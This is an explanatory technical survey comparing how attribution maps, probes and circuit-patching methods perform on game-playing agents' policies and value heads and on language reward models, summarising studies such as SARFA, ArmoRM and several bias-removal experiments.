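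Michaud and colleagues argue that attribution treats all changes in output as equally important. Suppose the three states an agent can reach have rewards of 10, 9.9 and 0. Multiplying every reward by 5 changes the first by 40 but doesn't affect which state the agent should choose. Swapping the first two rewards changes each by only 0.1, yet the agent should now choose the second state. Potential shaping can also change rewards a lot without affecting the best policy. The researchers suggest starting from EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions while ignoring rescaling and potential shaping. But EPIC is normally used to compare a learned reward with the true one, which chatbot developers don't have.

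### Explaining one move instead of the whole position

If the choice of target causes the problem, attribution should work better when the target is a particular action. Maps for game-playing agents make it possible to compare the two. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) introduced the blurring method and drew two maps for the same agent, one for its policy π and one for its value estimate V. If s is the original screen and s′ the blurred one, the importance of the blurred region is

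½‖π(s) − π(s′)‖² for the policy, and ½(V(s) − V(s′))² for the value

A third type of map uses the fall in Q(s, a) for the action the agent chose, where Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects after taking action a in state s.

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) show in *Explain Your Move* how all three can mislead. In one of their chess positions, the program Stockfish moves White's bishop to b6, where it traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but deleting it makes White's position much worse whatever move White plays, so the queen looks important in both the value map and the map of the chosen move's value. Deleting a black pawn on c6 makes another move, bishop to b4, more attractive. This changes the policy, so the pawn looks important in the policy map, although it doesn't affect how good the move to b6 is.

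Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), tries to exclude both pieces. It first uses softmax to turn the values of all the moves into shares, before and after deleting a piece. *Specificity* is the fall in the chosen move's share, Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â), where P(s, â) is the share of the chosen move â in the original position s, and s′ is the position without the piece. If deleting the piece lowers every move's value equally, Δp is zero because softmax depends only on the differences between values.

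The second term, *relevance*, measures whether the deletion rearranged the other moves. SARFA leaves out â, computes the softmax over the remaining moves before and after, and takes the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the two results. It converts this into K = 1/(1 + D), which is 1 if the other moves keep their relative values and approaches 0 as they change. The importance of the piece is the harmonic mean of the two terms:

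S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose there are only three moves. Bishop to b6 has a value of 3, while bishop to b4 and a third move each have a value of 1. The table uses invented values to show what happens when we delete each piece, including a white knight that protects the bishop on b6.

| Piece deleted | New values of the three moves | Fall in the chosen move's value | Δp | K | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
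| White queen | −6, −8, −8 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White knight | 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Black pawn | 3, 3, 1 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

SARFA handles the queen correctly. It does less well with the pawn, whose score the relevance term, K, lowers only from 0.48 to 0.45. The harmonic mean depends mostly on the smaller of its two terms, so K has little effect unless it is also small. It is debatable whether the pawn should score zero. Without the pawn, bishop to b4 would be just as good, so the pawn is part of the reason Stockfish rates b6 higher. SARFA is meant to explain what makes the chosen move good, which is not quite the same as explaining why it was chosen over the alternatives.

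Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players with ratings between 1600 and 2000. Each puzzle came with either no map or one of three kinds of map.

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Change in value and policy | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Change in the chosen move's value | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

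Players did much better with no map than with either of the older kinds. According to the paper's text, maps of the chosen move's value were marginally better than no map, but its figures show that players with these maps solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players with no map.

This is good evidence that the target affects how useful a map is to people, but only weak evidence that SARFA reveals how Stockfish chooses. A map that highlights the pieces involved in the right move would help players as a hint even if Stockfish had found the move another way. The same applies to a second test, in which SARFA agreed best with three expert players about which pieces mattered in 100 puzzles.

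### Testing maps by changing the game

Maps that target the policy can also fail. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims, across 11 papers, that were based on attribution maps of game-playing agents. Forty proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

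Blurring part of the screen creates images that the game would never produce. Atrey and colleagues instead used Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers change the game's state and then draws the screen normally. They tested three popular explanations, using three kinds of map for each.

The best-known claim is that Breakout agents learn to aim the ball at a "tunnel", a gap in the bricks that lets it reach the top rows. The attribution map does highlight the tunnel. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the highlight should follow the gap when the whole wall of bricks moves sideways. Instead, it faded when the researchers moved the wall left and grew stronger when they moved it right. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore it. The highlight depended on where the gap was, so it wasn't evidence that the agent could recognise tunnels in general.

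In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the score display was often as prominent on the maps as the player's own character. One explanation was that the agent used the score to track its route. The researchers froze the display, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps or filled it with random numbers. The agent collected less reward, typically because it died early, so the display did matter. But the display's prominence on the maps barely changed, however much the agent's play suffered. The correlations between the change in prominence and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

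The third claim, that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies, was based on maps in which enemies seemed to become more prominent as they approached. Over 1,000 frames, there was no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and its prominence. When the researchers moved enemies closer or further away, the correlation between distance and prominence was between −0.06 and 0.04 for each of the five enemies.

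These tests cover one training method and two games. Atrey and colleagues conclude that maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. Michaud and colleagues used their gradient map this way, following it with hand-made images. The Amidar display illustrates the limits of maps, since the map correctly identified it as something the agent used but did not show how the agent used it.

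### A value map that survived its test

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had more success with the value head of an agent that plays CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of a randomly generated level. The agent earns a reward only for collecting the coin, so the value head estimates the chance of finishing the level, with a slight discount for time.

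Instead of attributing this estimate to pixels, the researchers attributed it to activations in the third of the network's five image-processing layers. They used *integrated gradients*, which raises all the activations together from zero to their actual values and averages the gradient along the way. If F computes the value from the activations, the share of activation aᵢ is

aᵢ · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂aᵢ)(αa) dα

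The shares add up to the value minus what F would output if every activation were zero. Averaging along the path captures contributions that ordinary gradients can miss. In the scorer r = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), the gradient is zero when both items are present, but integrated gradients gives each item a share of ½, because the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path.

The researchers grouped the activations into a few features and inspected what each responded to. One detected buzzsaws, another coins, and another enemies moving left. This also helped them explain sudden errors in the value estimate, such as a drop from 94% to 85% when the network mistook the crouching player for a buzzsaw. That error lasted a single step and didn't affect what the agent did, so correctly explaining the value again did not explain a choice.

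Hilton and colleagues tested the features by editing the next layer's weights so that the layer ignored one feature. If that feature detected buzzsaws, an agent without it should run into more buzzsaws but otherwise play normally. They tested each agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused it to fail.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
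| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The edits had almost exactly the predicted effects. Failures caused by enemies moving right also rose in the last row, but enemies can change direction. These results are much stronger evidence than a map that looks sensible, because the researchers predicted a specific change in behaviour and then produced it. The explanation was still incomplete. The original agent hit a buzzsaw in 32.20% of levels when buzzsaws were made invisible. The edited agent hit them less often than that, so it must have had some other way of detecting them.

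The test worked partly because of the network's design. The value and the policy share every layer, including the last, which has one output for the value and nine for the actions, so a feature that affects the value can easily affect the policy too. Editing a reward model in this way would not affect a chatbot that has finished training.

Training on many random levels also seems to have mattered. Two of the researchers judged an average of 20% of the features interpretable in agents trained on only 100 fixed levels, compared with 84% in agents trained on 100,000. They call these judgements subjective, and they say their explanation, that diverse training produces interpretable features, is highly unproven.

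Some features also had the wrong sign, such as buzzsaws, which appeared to raise the value. Hilton and colleagues suspect that this happens when features nearly always occur together. For example, a coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. If seeing the end should raise the value by 2 percentage points, the network could add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Either way, its predictions in training would be the same, but the attributions would differ.

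This ambiguity also mattered for the policy. Other researchers later ran the same trained agent in a slightly different version of the game, with the coin in a random place, and the agent usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. The value maps had correctly shown the coin as a positive sign in levels where it was always at the end, but they didn't show what the agent would do when the coin was somewhere else.

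### Tests on language reward models

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on verifiers that score written solutions to mathematics problems. They removed or changed large parts of the input. Removing the question usually changed the score less than removing half of the solution. Changing the numbers in the question often had a larger effect than removing the question.

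To measure the effect on choices, the researchers also had a small Llama model write eight solutions to each problem and a verifier pick the one with the highest score. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions on four sets of problems, for a verifier that scores whole solutions and one that scores steps.

| What the verifier saw | Whole-solution verifier | Step verifier |
|---|---|---|
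| Everything | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| No question | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| No second half of the solution | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| The wrong question | 24.0% | 23.2% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that verifiers mainly check whether a solution is consistent, and that the question matters little, but their figures don't fully support this. The model's accuracy was 24.8% without a verifier. The whole-solution verifier added 10.4 percentage points when it saw everything, and removing the question reduced that gain by 3.0 points. Giving it the wrong question lowered accuracy below 24.8%.

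Removing the question and replacing it probably have different effects because solutions usually repeat the question's important numbers. Removing it therefore loses little information, just as removing one item has no effect in the scorer that needs only a source or a worked example. A wrong question, however, contradicts the solution. The question's measured importance depends on what the researcher puts in its place, whether the researcher is explaining the score or the final choice.

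Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, took the unusual step of judging an attribution method by the policy it helps to train. They started with a reward model that scores each step of a solution and estimated how much each token contributed to the score of its step. If e is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the reward model, and e₀ represents a neutral "null" token, the estimate is

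I = ∇R · (e − e₀)

where ∇R is the gradient of the step's score with respect to e. This approximates how much the score would fall if the null token replaced the real one, and needs only one forward and one backward pass for all the tokens. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses Shapley-style shares for a similar purpose, hiding words behind a mask symbol and scoring the resulting text.

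Wu and colleagues gave each token a fixed amount of the step's reward or penalty, plus an amount that depended on the absolute value of I. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with these rewards. The average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 48.0% when training rewarded only correct final answers and 50.6% when every token in a step also received the same step reward. Distributing part of the step reward by attribution raised it to 53.8%. In this case, an explanation of a score helped improve a policy.

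But the method was sensitive to the choice of null token. Accuracy was 53.8% with a padding token, 51.4% with a list of zeros and 50.3% with the token that marks the end of a reply, which was no better than treating all tokens in a step equally. Wu and colleagues think the end marker not only removes the original token but also adds information about whether the reply is complete, which affects the reward model's score. Accuracy also fell, to 52.6%, when they used the sign of I to reward tokens that seemed to raise the score and penalise those that seemed to lower it. The attributions were apparently better at finding the tokens that mattered than at determining whether they helped or hurt.

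Explanations in words have these difficulties too. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, tested explanations of why a reward model preferred one reply to another. They added the supposedly rewarded behaviour to the worse reply and removed it from the better one. For explanations written by GPT-4o, both edits moved the score in the predicted direction only 35–38% of the time. The test checked only the direction of the change, not whether the edits reversed the reward model's preference. Nadaf similarly reports that, in two reward models, an internal component's share of the score did not predict the effect of intervening on it.

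### Separating the target from the method

Experiments so far often change several things at once. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) came closer to separating them. Its agents output a Q-value for every action and choose the action with the highest one, so the Q-values contain information about both how good the situation is and how much better one action is than another.

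To test a map, the researchers covered the whole screen and uncovered it in steps, starting with the pixels the map ranked highest. If the map is accurate, the agent's original output should return quickly. They measured this recovery separately for the value of the chosen action and for its *advantage*, which is its value relative to that of the state as a whole. The table compares ordinary occlusion with SARFA on 1,000 states per game, using black to cover the screen. Higher numbers are better.

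| Game | Value: occlusion | Value: SARFA | Advantage: occlusion | Advantage: SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 3.08 | 0.83 | 1.23 | 1.70 |
| Breakout | 3.16 | 1.97 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Frostbite | 5.65 | 1.53 | 0.59 | 1.22 |
| Space Invaders | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

In all four games, occlusion explains the value better and SARFA explains the advantage better. The results vary greatly between states, but such a consistent reversal is hard to attribute to chance. None of the SARFA maps the researchers examined highlighted the score display, while maps from the other methods regularly did. The display is a good clue to how well the game is going, but much less useful for deciding where to move.

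When Huber and colleagues covered pixels with random noise instead of black, SARFA's result for the advantage in Pac-Man fell from 1.70 to −0.74, below the −0.22 they got by ranking pixels at random. When they also used noise to make the SARFA maps, the result rose to 1.12, but those maps did about as badly as random ones when the pixels were covered with black. The target was the same throughout, so this failure comes from the attribution method.

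They found that the original blurring method clearly failed in the opposite way. When they replaced the weights of the agent's last layer with random numbers, its choices should have changed completely, but the map barely changed. Using black instead of blur made little difference. Measuring the effect on the chosen action instead of all the actions made the map far more sensitive to those weights.

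This suggests sorting the other failures by whether they would remain if the attribution were perfect. The white queen raises the value of every move, and the Seaquest reward network depends on the score display, so a perfect map of either score would still highlight them. Only explaining a different quantity can help in these cases. By contrast, the effects of the null token and of removing or replacing a question come from how the method represents missing information. Explaining the difference between two replies' scores can remove the prompt offset, but the developer still has to choose a null token.

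The maps of the Breakout tunnel and the approaching enemies in Amidar belong in neither group. They already targeted the agent's actions, and the mistake was to infer a strategy from a highlighted region. A better target or method might have changed the maps, but the researchers would still have had to move the bricks and the enemies to find out whether the agent followed that strategy.

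## What probes find in scorers and in policies

A probe tests for a named property, so the researcher doesn't have to guess what a highlighted region means. But a probe can't show that the network uses the property, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also notes. How to check whether it does depends on whether the output is a score or a choice.

### Readable properties that change nothing

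Suppose the last layer of a game-playing agent has two activations, h = (h₁, h₂), which feed three outputs. The weights are (2, 1) for the value head, (3, 1) for the jump logit and (1, 1) for the run logit. The activations shift by (0, 2) when the end of the level is near and by (1, −2) when there is a gap ahead. The effect of each shift on an output is the dot product of the shift and that output's weights.

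| Property | Value | Logit for jumping | Logit for running | Lead of jumping over running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End is near | +2 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Gap ahead | 0 | +1 | −1 | +2 |

If the activations are (1, 1) with neither a gap nor the end of the level, they are (1, 3) with only the end, (2, −1) with only the gap, and (2, 1) with both. A probe can detect the gap perfectly by checking whether h₁ is above 1.5, and the end of the level by checking whether 2h₁ + h₂ is above 4. But the gap has no effect on the value, and the end of the level has no effect on the choice between jumping and running.

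If a property shifts the final activation by *d*, it changes a score by w·d, where *w* is the head vector, so the score stays the same when *d* is at right angles to *w*. In a policy, the same shift changes the lead of action *a*'s logit over action *b*'s by (w_a − w_b)·d. A chatbot has so many tokens that almost any property can affect the choice between some pair of them, whereas a reward model has only one head vector.

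A gap raises h₁ and lowers h₂, and the two effects on the value cancel. This is clear from comparing *w* with the shift. The weights of the probe would be misleading here because the gap detector uses only h₁, which has a weight of 2 in the value head, so comparing *w* with them would suggest that gaps raise the value.

These tests are exact only immediately before the output weights. At earlier points, the layers that follow can turn an apparently irrelevant property into part of the score. In one reward model that Nadaf examined, the score difference between two replies reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network. For earlier layers, researchers can use *amnesic probing*, which *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes as removing the information associated with a property and measuring the effect on behaviour.

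### Removing biases from reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, removed properties from the final activations of five reward models. To find a direction for length, they averaged the activations for verbose correct answers to school mathematics questions, subtracted the average for concise ones, and rescaled the result to length 1. They then removed this direction, *p*, from the activation of every reply:

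h′ = h − (p·h)p

With a linear head, removing the direction *p* from *h* lowers the score by (p·h)(w·p), so it has no effect if *p* is at right angles to *w*. Removing *p* is equivalent to replacing the head vector *w* with w − (w·p)p and leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

The researchers also trained classifiers on the same activations to tell verbose answers from concise ones. The table shows the classifiers' performance (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) and how often each reward model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one.

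| Reward model | Readability of length | Accuracy, concise answers | Accuracy, verbose answers | Verbose answers after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.837 | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.996 | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.999 | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 1.000 | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.000 | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |

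Probes could read length almost perfectly in the four newer models, but making the correct answer verbose lowered accuracy by anywhere from 7.5 to 25 points. In DeBERTa, an older model, length was hardest to read but had the largest effect, in the opposite direction. How well probes could read length therefore didn't indicate how strongly length affected the score or in which direction.

The same method worked well on hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average, and removing the hedging direction brought the loss below 2 points in every model. The method also reduced some models' preference for answers in particular positions in a list. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a harder successor to RewardBench, fell by less than a point after each correction.

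Correcting the score had less effect on choices. When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, removing length from the score raised their average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of this gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the other four changed by at most 0.2 points.

The method failed on sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user. On one benchmark, Skywork-Qwen-8B switched to a user's wrong answer 36.5% of the time without the method and 16.0% with it. But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, it also accepted a user's correct answer less often, with the rate falling from 57.0% to 16.8%. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement overlaps with useful information in the activations.

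Overlap is a problem because removing one feature's direction from the head vector also changes how much the other feature adds to the score. For example, let the head vector be w = (2, 1), and suppose that a correct answer shifts the activations by (1, 0) and agreement with the user shifts them by (0.6, 0.8). Each adds 2 points to the score. Removing the agreement direction from w leaves (0.8, −0.6), so agreement no longer adds anything, but correctness now adds only 0.8 points.

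### A reward model with 19 labelled heads

Developers can also build probes into the score. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) froze all but the last layer of a reward model trained on comparisons, then fitted 19 linear heads to ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The resulting model, ArmoRM, has a small gating network that uses the prompt to weight each head. Its score is the weighted sum of the heads after a correction for verbosity.

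How much a readable property affects this score depends on the prompt. Suppose reply A scores 0.5 higher than reply B on a safety head. If the gating network gives that head a weight of 0.02 for a question about algebra and 0.6 for a question about explosives, the safety head adds 0.01 to the score difference for the algebra question and 0.3 for the explosives question.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it was built from, and accuracy on reasoning rose from 86.4% to 97.3%. Both models have the same frozen layers, so the original head must have left useful information in them unused. Wang and colleagues needed further ratings and comparisons to train ArmoRM to use it.

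Chatbots contain such information too. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRM*, passed a frozen chatbot's activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. They trained a small scorer on 128 directions that were active more often for preferred replies and 128 that were active more often for rejected ones. The scorer was more accurate than four conventionally trained reward models on a truthfulness dataset and more accurate than most of them on two safety datasets. The chatbot therefore represents much of what distinguishes better replies from worse ones, but the experiment doesn't show that it uses this information when it writes.

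ArmoRM's labels should make it unusually easy to check what a score depends on. In 2026, an independent researcher audited them and posted the results on an online forum. To pass the audit's tests on a dataset, a head had to favour the preferred reply at least 65% of the time. Only 1 of the 19 heads passed on 800 comparisons from HH-RLHF, where people chose the more helpful or less harmful reply. On RewardBench, whose comparisons target particular abilities, 17 passed, and 18 passed on pairs made from the HelpSteer2 ratings.

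Four heads predicted human judgement above chance on HH-RLHF, although the audit's summary reports only one. The other three were right 57–61% of the time, which would be very unlikely by chance with 800 pairs. The verbosity head was right only 39% of the time, but even a perfect measure of verbosity would do badly if people preferred shorter replies. When the auditor chose HelpSteer2 pairs that differed mainly in verbosity, the same head was right 95% of the time. The helpfulness head was right only 67% of the time on pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, and four heads with other labels did slightly better on those pairs.

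The auditor also trained probes on the final activations to predict whether each head's score was above its median, and they were 74–92% accurate. Each head is a linear function of those activations, so probes could do this well even for a head with random weights. The results are therefore not evidence that the labels are right.

The audit is a single forum study of one model. It used the first 800 HH-RLHF pairs in the file rather than a random sample, so the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness is uncertain. A mistake in matching labels to outputs would invalidate the results for individual heads. Still, the audit illustrates that a head's ability to predict preferences is a poor test of its label unless the data isolate the quality the label names.

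### Neurons for helpfulness and harmlessness

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for helpfulness and harmlessness in individual neurons. They trained 54 small reward models, built on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF, the harmlessness comparisons, or both. In each model, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on the relevant data. When they compared the helpful and harmless models, about 50% of the neurons selected in at least one of the two models were selected in both, compared with 30% for random neurons from the same layers.

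High average activation is weaker evidence of a neuron's role than a trained probe, because some neurons may be highly active on any text. Tanwar and Atanasova therefore set the selected neurons to zero. In the harmless models, this lowered accuracy on harmlessness tests by about 12 points on average and slightly raised accuracy on helpfulness tests. In the helpful models, it lowered accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised accuracy on harmlessness tests by about 5. They conclude that each group of neurons promotes its own objective and inhibits the other.

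The detailed results allow a simpler explanation. One pair of tests checks whether a model prefers a refusal when the request is dangerous and an answer when the request only sounds dangerous.

| Model | Should refuse: before | Should refuse: after | Should answer: before | Should answer: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 98.7% | 71.2% | 5.8% | 32.8% |
| Helpful | 11.5% | 27.5% | 91.4% | 70.1% |

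All four results move towards 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. The harmless model starts with a strong preference for refusing, so weakening that preference automatically helps on tests where refusing is wrong. The researchers also found that removing the neurons moved the scores closer to zero. The neurons clearly matter, but a rise in accuracy from 6% to 33% doesn't show that they had been suppressing a separate ability to recognise good answers.

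The shared neurons mattered most in the models trained on both objectives. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, while removing neurons specific to one objective lowered it by at most 1.2 points. The researchers then copied the shared neurons' activations from the helpful and harmless models into the combined model. On harmlessness tests, activations from the two models tended to move accuracy in opposite directions, whereas those of random neurons tended to move it in the same direction. The difference was much smaller on helpfulness tests, so the evidence that the objectives compete for the same neurons is limited to harmlessness tests and small models.

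### Chess concepts and the value head

AlphaZero is useful for comparing a scorer with a policy because its value head and policy head both use the output of the same 20 layers. McGrath and colleagues probed those layers for well over a hundred concepts, including components of Stockfish's evaluation. Many became readable after about 32,000 training steps. Probe accuracy typically rose through the first ten layers and then levelled off, which suggests that the later layers choose moves or compute something the researchers didn't probe for.

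Finding a concept in the shared layers doesn't determine which head uses it, if either does. To study the value head, the researchers fitted a second model that predicts its output from the concepts themselves:

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

where *c* lists the concept values for a position. When *c* contained only differences in the number of each piece, the weights approached the conventional values of the pieces by about 128,000 steps. With broader concepts, material became important first, followed by king safety, threats and mobility.

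One concept, Stockfish's "imbalance", was readable in early layers but not in the last shared layer, and its weight in the value model was close to zero. Together, these results are much stronger evidence that the value head doesn't use imbalance directly than either would be alone. McGrath and colleagues didn't test this directly by removing the concept and measuring the effect.

They also found that networks can choose differently in positions that many experts consider equal. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, Black has two popular third moves. Two training runs gave one of these moves a probability of about 90%, and two more runs gave the other a similar probability. If the moves are equally good, a probe for anything that affects the position's value won't explain this preference.

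### When value needs more information than choice

*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) gives an example from Ninja, a game with randomly generated levels. Two levels begin with essentially the same scene, and the agent should move right in both, but it needs 24 steps to finish one and 50 to finish the other. With a reward of 10 at the end and a discount factor of, say, 0.99, the starting values are 10 × 0.99²⁴ ≈ 7.9 and 10 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 6.1. The agent can't see the rest of the level, so it can predict these values only by recognising the level, for example from the colour of the background.

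An agent trained on 200 levels seemed to do this. The value it predicted rose almost steadily as it moved through a Ninja level, as if the prediction were based on the number of steps remaining. An agent trained on 10,000 levels predicted values less accurately but played better on new levels.

When a value head and a policy share layers, training adjusts those layers to reduce the errors of both. A feature that identifies the level can therefore persist because it improves the value prediction, even if the policy gives it the same weight for every action. The "end is near" property in the two-activation example is like this. The policy may also come to depend on the feature by mistake, which Raileanu and Fergus argue is why shared networks generalise poorly. A probe would detect the feature whether or not the policy depends on it.

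Researchers tested the argument by giving the policy and the value separate networks. The policy network also learned to predict each action's advantage, which depends less on the length of the level than the value does. On new levels of 16 games, the average score was 62% higher than that of a standard agent with shared layers. Results were worse in the four games where they tried keeping the layers shared or training the policy network to predict value instead of advantage. This supports their explanation only indirectly, because they measured performance and not what the networks represent.

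Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) did measure it in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, by estimating how much information the activations contained about various properties in the same 16 games. Compared with a shared network, a separate value network had 35% more information about which level the agent was in and 48% less about which action it had taken. A separate policy network had 20% less information about the level than the shared network and 23% more about the action.

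They also show that a value network can need *less* information than a policy. Suppose an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and earns a point for each one it correctly accepts or rejects. If it never makes a mistake and five parts remain, the value is 5 whether the next part is good or defective. A network that represents only the value would not represent whether the next part is good, which is the one fact needed to choose the next action. Value networks and policies therefore need different information, and which needs more depends on the environment.

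### Failures common to both kinds of network

In either kind of network, a probe can seem to detect one property when it is detecting another that is correlated with it. In the ArmoRM audit, the helpfulness and correctness heads had a correlation of 0.94, so a probe for one would largely succeed by detecting the other. In Ninja, a probe for the number of remaining steps could succeed by detecting the background. Testing on data in which the two properties vary separately can reveal this, as the targeted HelpSteer2 pairs did for verbosity.

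The data can also change along with the network. Garcin and colleagues found 37% more information about value in a separate policy network than in a shared one, although the separate network wasn't trained to predict value. The value network had influenced training in a way that led the agent into situations where the screen contained more information about value, and the policy network didn't extract a larger share of it.

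A failed probe is also inconclusive, because a simple probe can miss information in a complicated form. Even a successful probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. McGrath and colleagues searched AlphaZero's later layers for patterns without using a list of concepts, and most of the patterns they found remain unexplained. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes a search for chess concepts that people don't yet have.

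## What circuit methods find in scorers and in policies

A probe can show that a network represents a fact, but not how the network computes that fact or passes it on. Researchers who study circuits try to trace those steps. A *circuit* is a small set of components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular computation. The networks in this section are transformers, the design behind almost all current language models. Each transformer layer has *attention heads*, which copy information between positions in the text, and an *MLP* (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Both add their results to a running total called the *residual stream*. The final total is the activation *h* that feeds the output weights.

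### Where the contrast comes from

Circuit studies of language models commonly patch between two closely matched prompts and measure a logit difference, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" in the Eiffel Tower example. Suppose one component detects that the sentence needs a city and adds 2 to the logit of every city. If we replace its activation with one from a prompt about cookery, the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" both fall by 2, so the logit difference stays the same. The component explains why the answer is a city but not why it is Paris, which we could miss if we measured only the logit of "Paris".

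A reward model produces only one number per run, so there is no second output to subtract from it. Suppose a component adds 2 points to the score of every reply when the prompt contains "please". Patching in the component's activation from a prompt without that word lowers reply A's score by 2 points, but the same patch lowers the other replies' scores equally, so A's lead over them doesn't change.

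In a preference pair, the two replies provide the missing contrast. The researcher runs the prompt with reply A and with reply B, then patches activations from the second run into the first. The "please" component has the same activation in both runs, so swapping it has no effect. Only components that respond differently to the two replies can change the score. The pair also provides a scale, because replacing A entirely with B would lower the score by A's lead. If the lead is 1.0 and patching one component lowers the score by 0.4, the effect is 40% of the lead.

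This contrast is harder to control than the one in a language model. The Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts differ only in the landmark's name, but two replies to a question may differ in length and in every word, so the tenth word of one has no natural counterpart in the other.

### Splitting a reward by layer

Most circuit software assumes that a network ends in one logit per token. In reward-lens, Nadaf replaces those output weights with the reward model's single head vector *w*. Because the residual stream is a sum, the score is too:

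r = w·h₀ + Σ_ℓ (w·attn_ℓ + w·mlp_ℓ) + b

Here h₀ is the initial representation of the reply's last token, and attn_ℓ and mlp_ℓ are what the attention heads and the MLP of layer ℓ add to it. The formula omits the rescaling the network applies just before the output head. Subtracting the same sum for another reply, term by term, gives how much each component contributes to the first reply's lead over the other.

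These shares count only what a component adds to the score directly. Suppose the MLP in layer 1 detects that a reply states a cooking time, but its output is at right angles to *w*. The MLP in layer 20 uses that signal to add 1 point. Layer 20's share is then 1 point and layer 1's is zero, but patching either one would remove the point. If layer 25 contains a backup that adds the point whenever layer 20 fails to, patching layer 20 would not change the score. Attribution and patching can therefore give different results even if both are working properly.

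Nadaf studied two reward models with 8 billion parameters, Skywork and ArmoRM, using about 695 pairs of replies per model from RewardBench: 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. In Skywork, much of one reply's lead over the other appeared only near the end of the network. In ArmoRM, the lead reached half its final size earlier, between 64% and 78% of the way through the network on average, though where this happened varied much more from pair to pair. In both models, the last MLP had one of the ten largest shares of the lead in at least 192 of the 200 pairs for helpfulness, safety and correctness. By this measure, most of the reward seems to come from the last few layers.

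Patching gave very different results. For each of the 64 attention and MLP components in turn, Nadaf replaced the activations in the run with the better reply with those from the run with the worse one. The table shows the rank correlation between the size of a component's share and the size of its patching effect. A value of 1 would mean that both methods rank the components in the same order, and 0 that the two orders are unrelated.

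| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

For helpfulness in Skywork, the last three MLPs had the largest shares, at 5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points, but patching them had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP changed the score by 30.3 points. Nadaf attributes this mismatch to redundancy, because other routes can compensate for a late component but nothing can compensate for an early one. Nadaf also suggests that the mismatch is larger in reward models than in language models, because a single output leaves more room for compensation.

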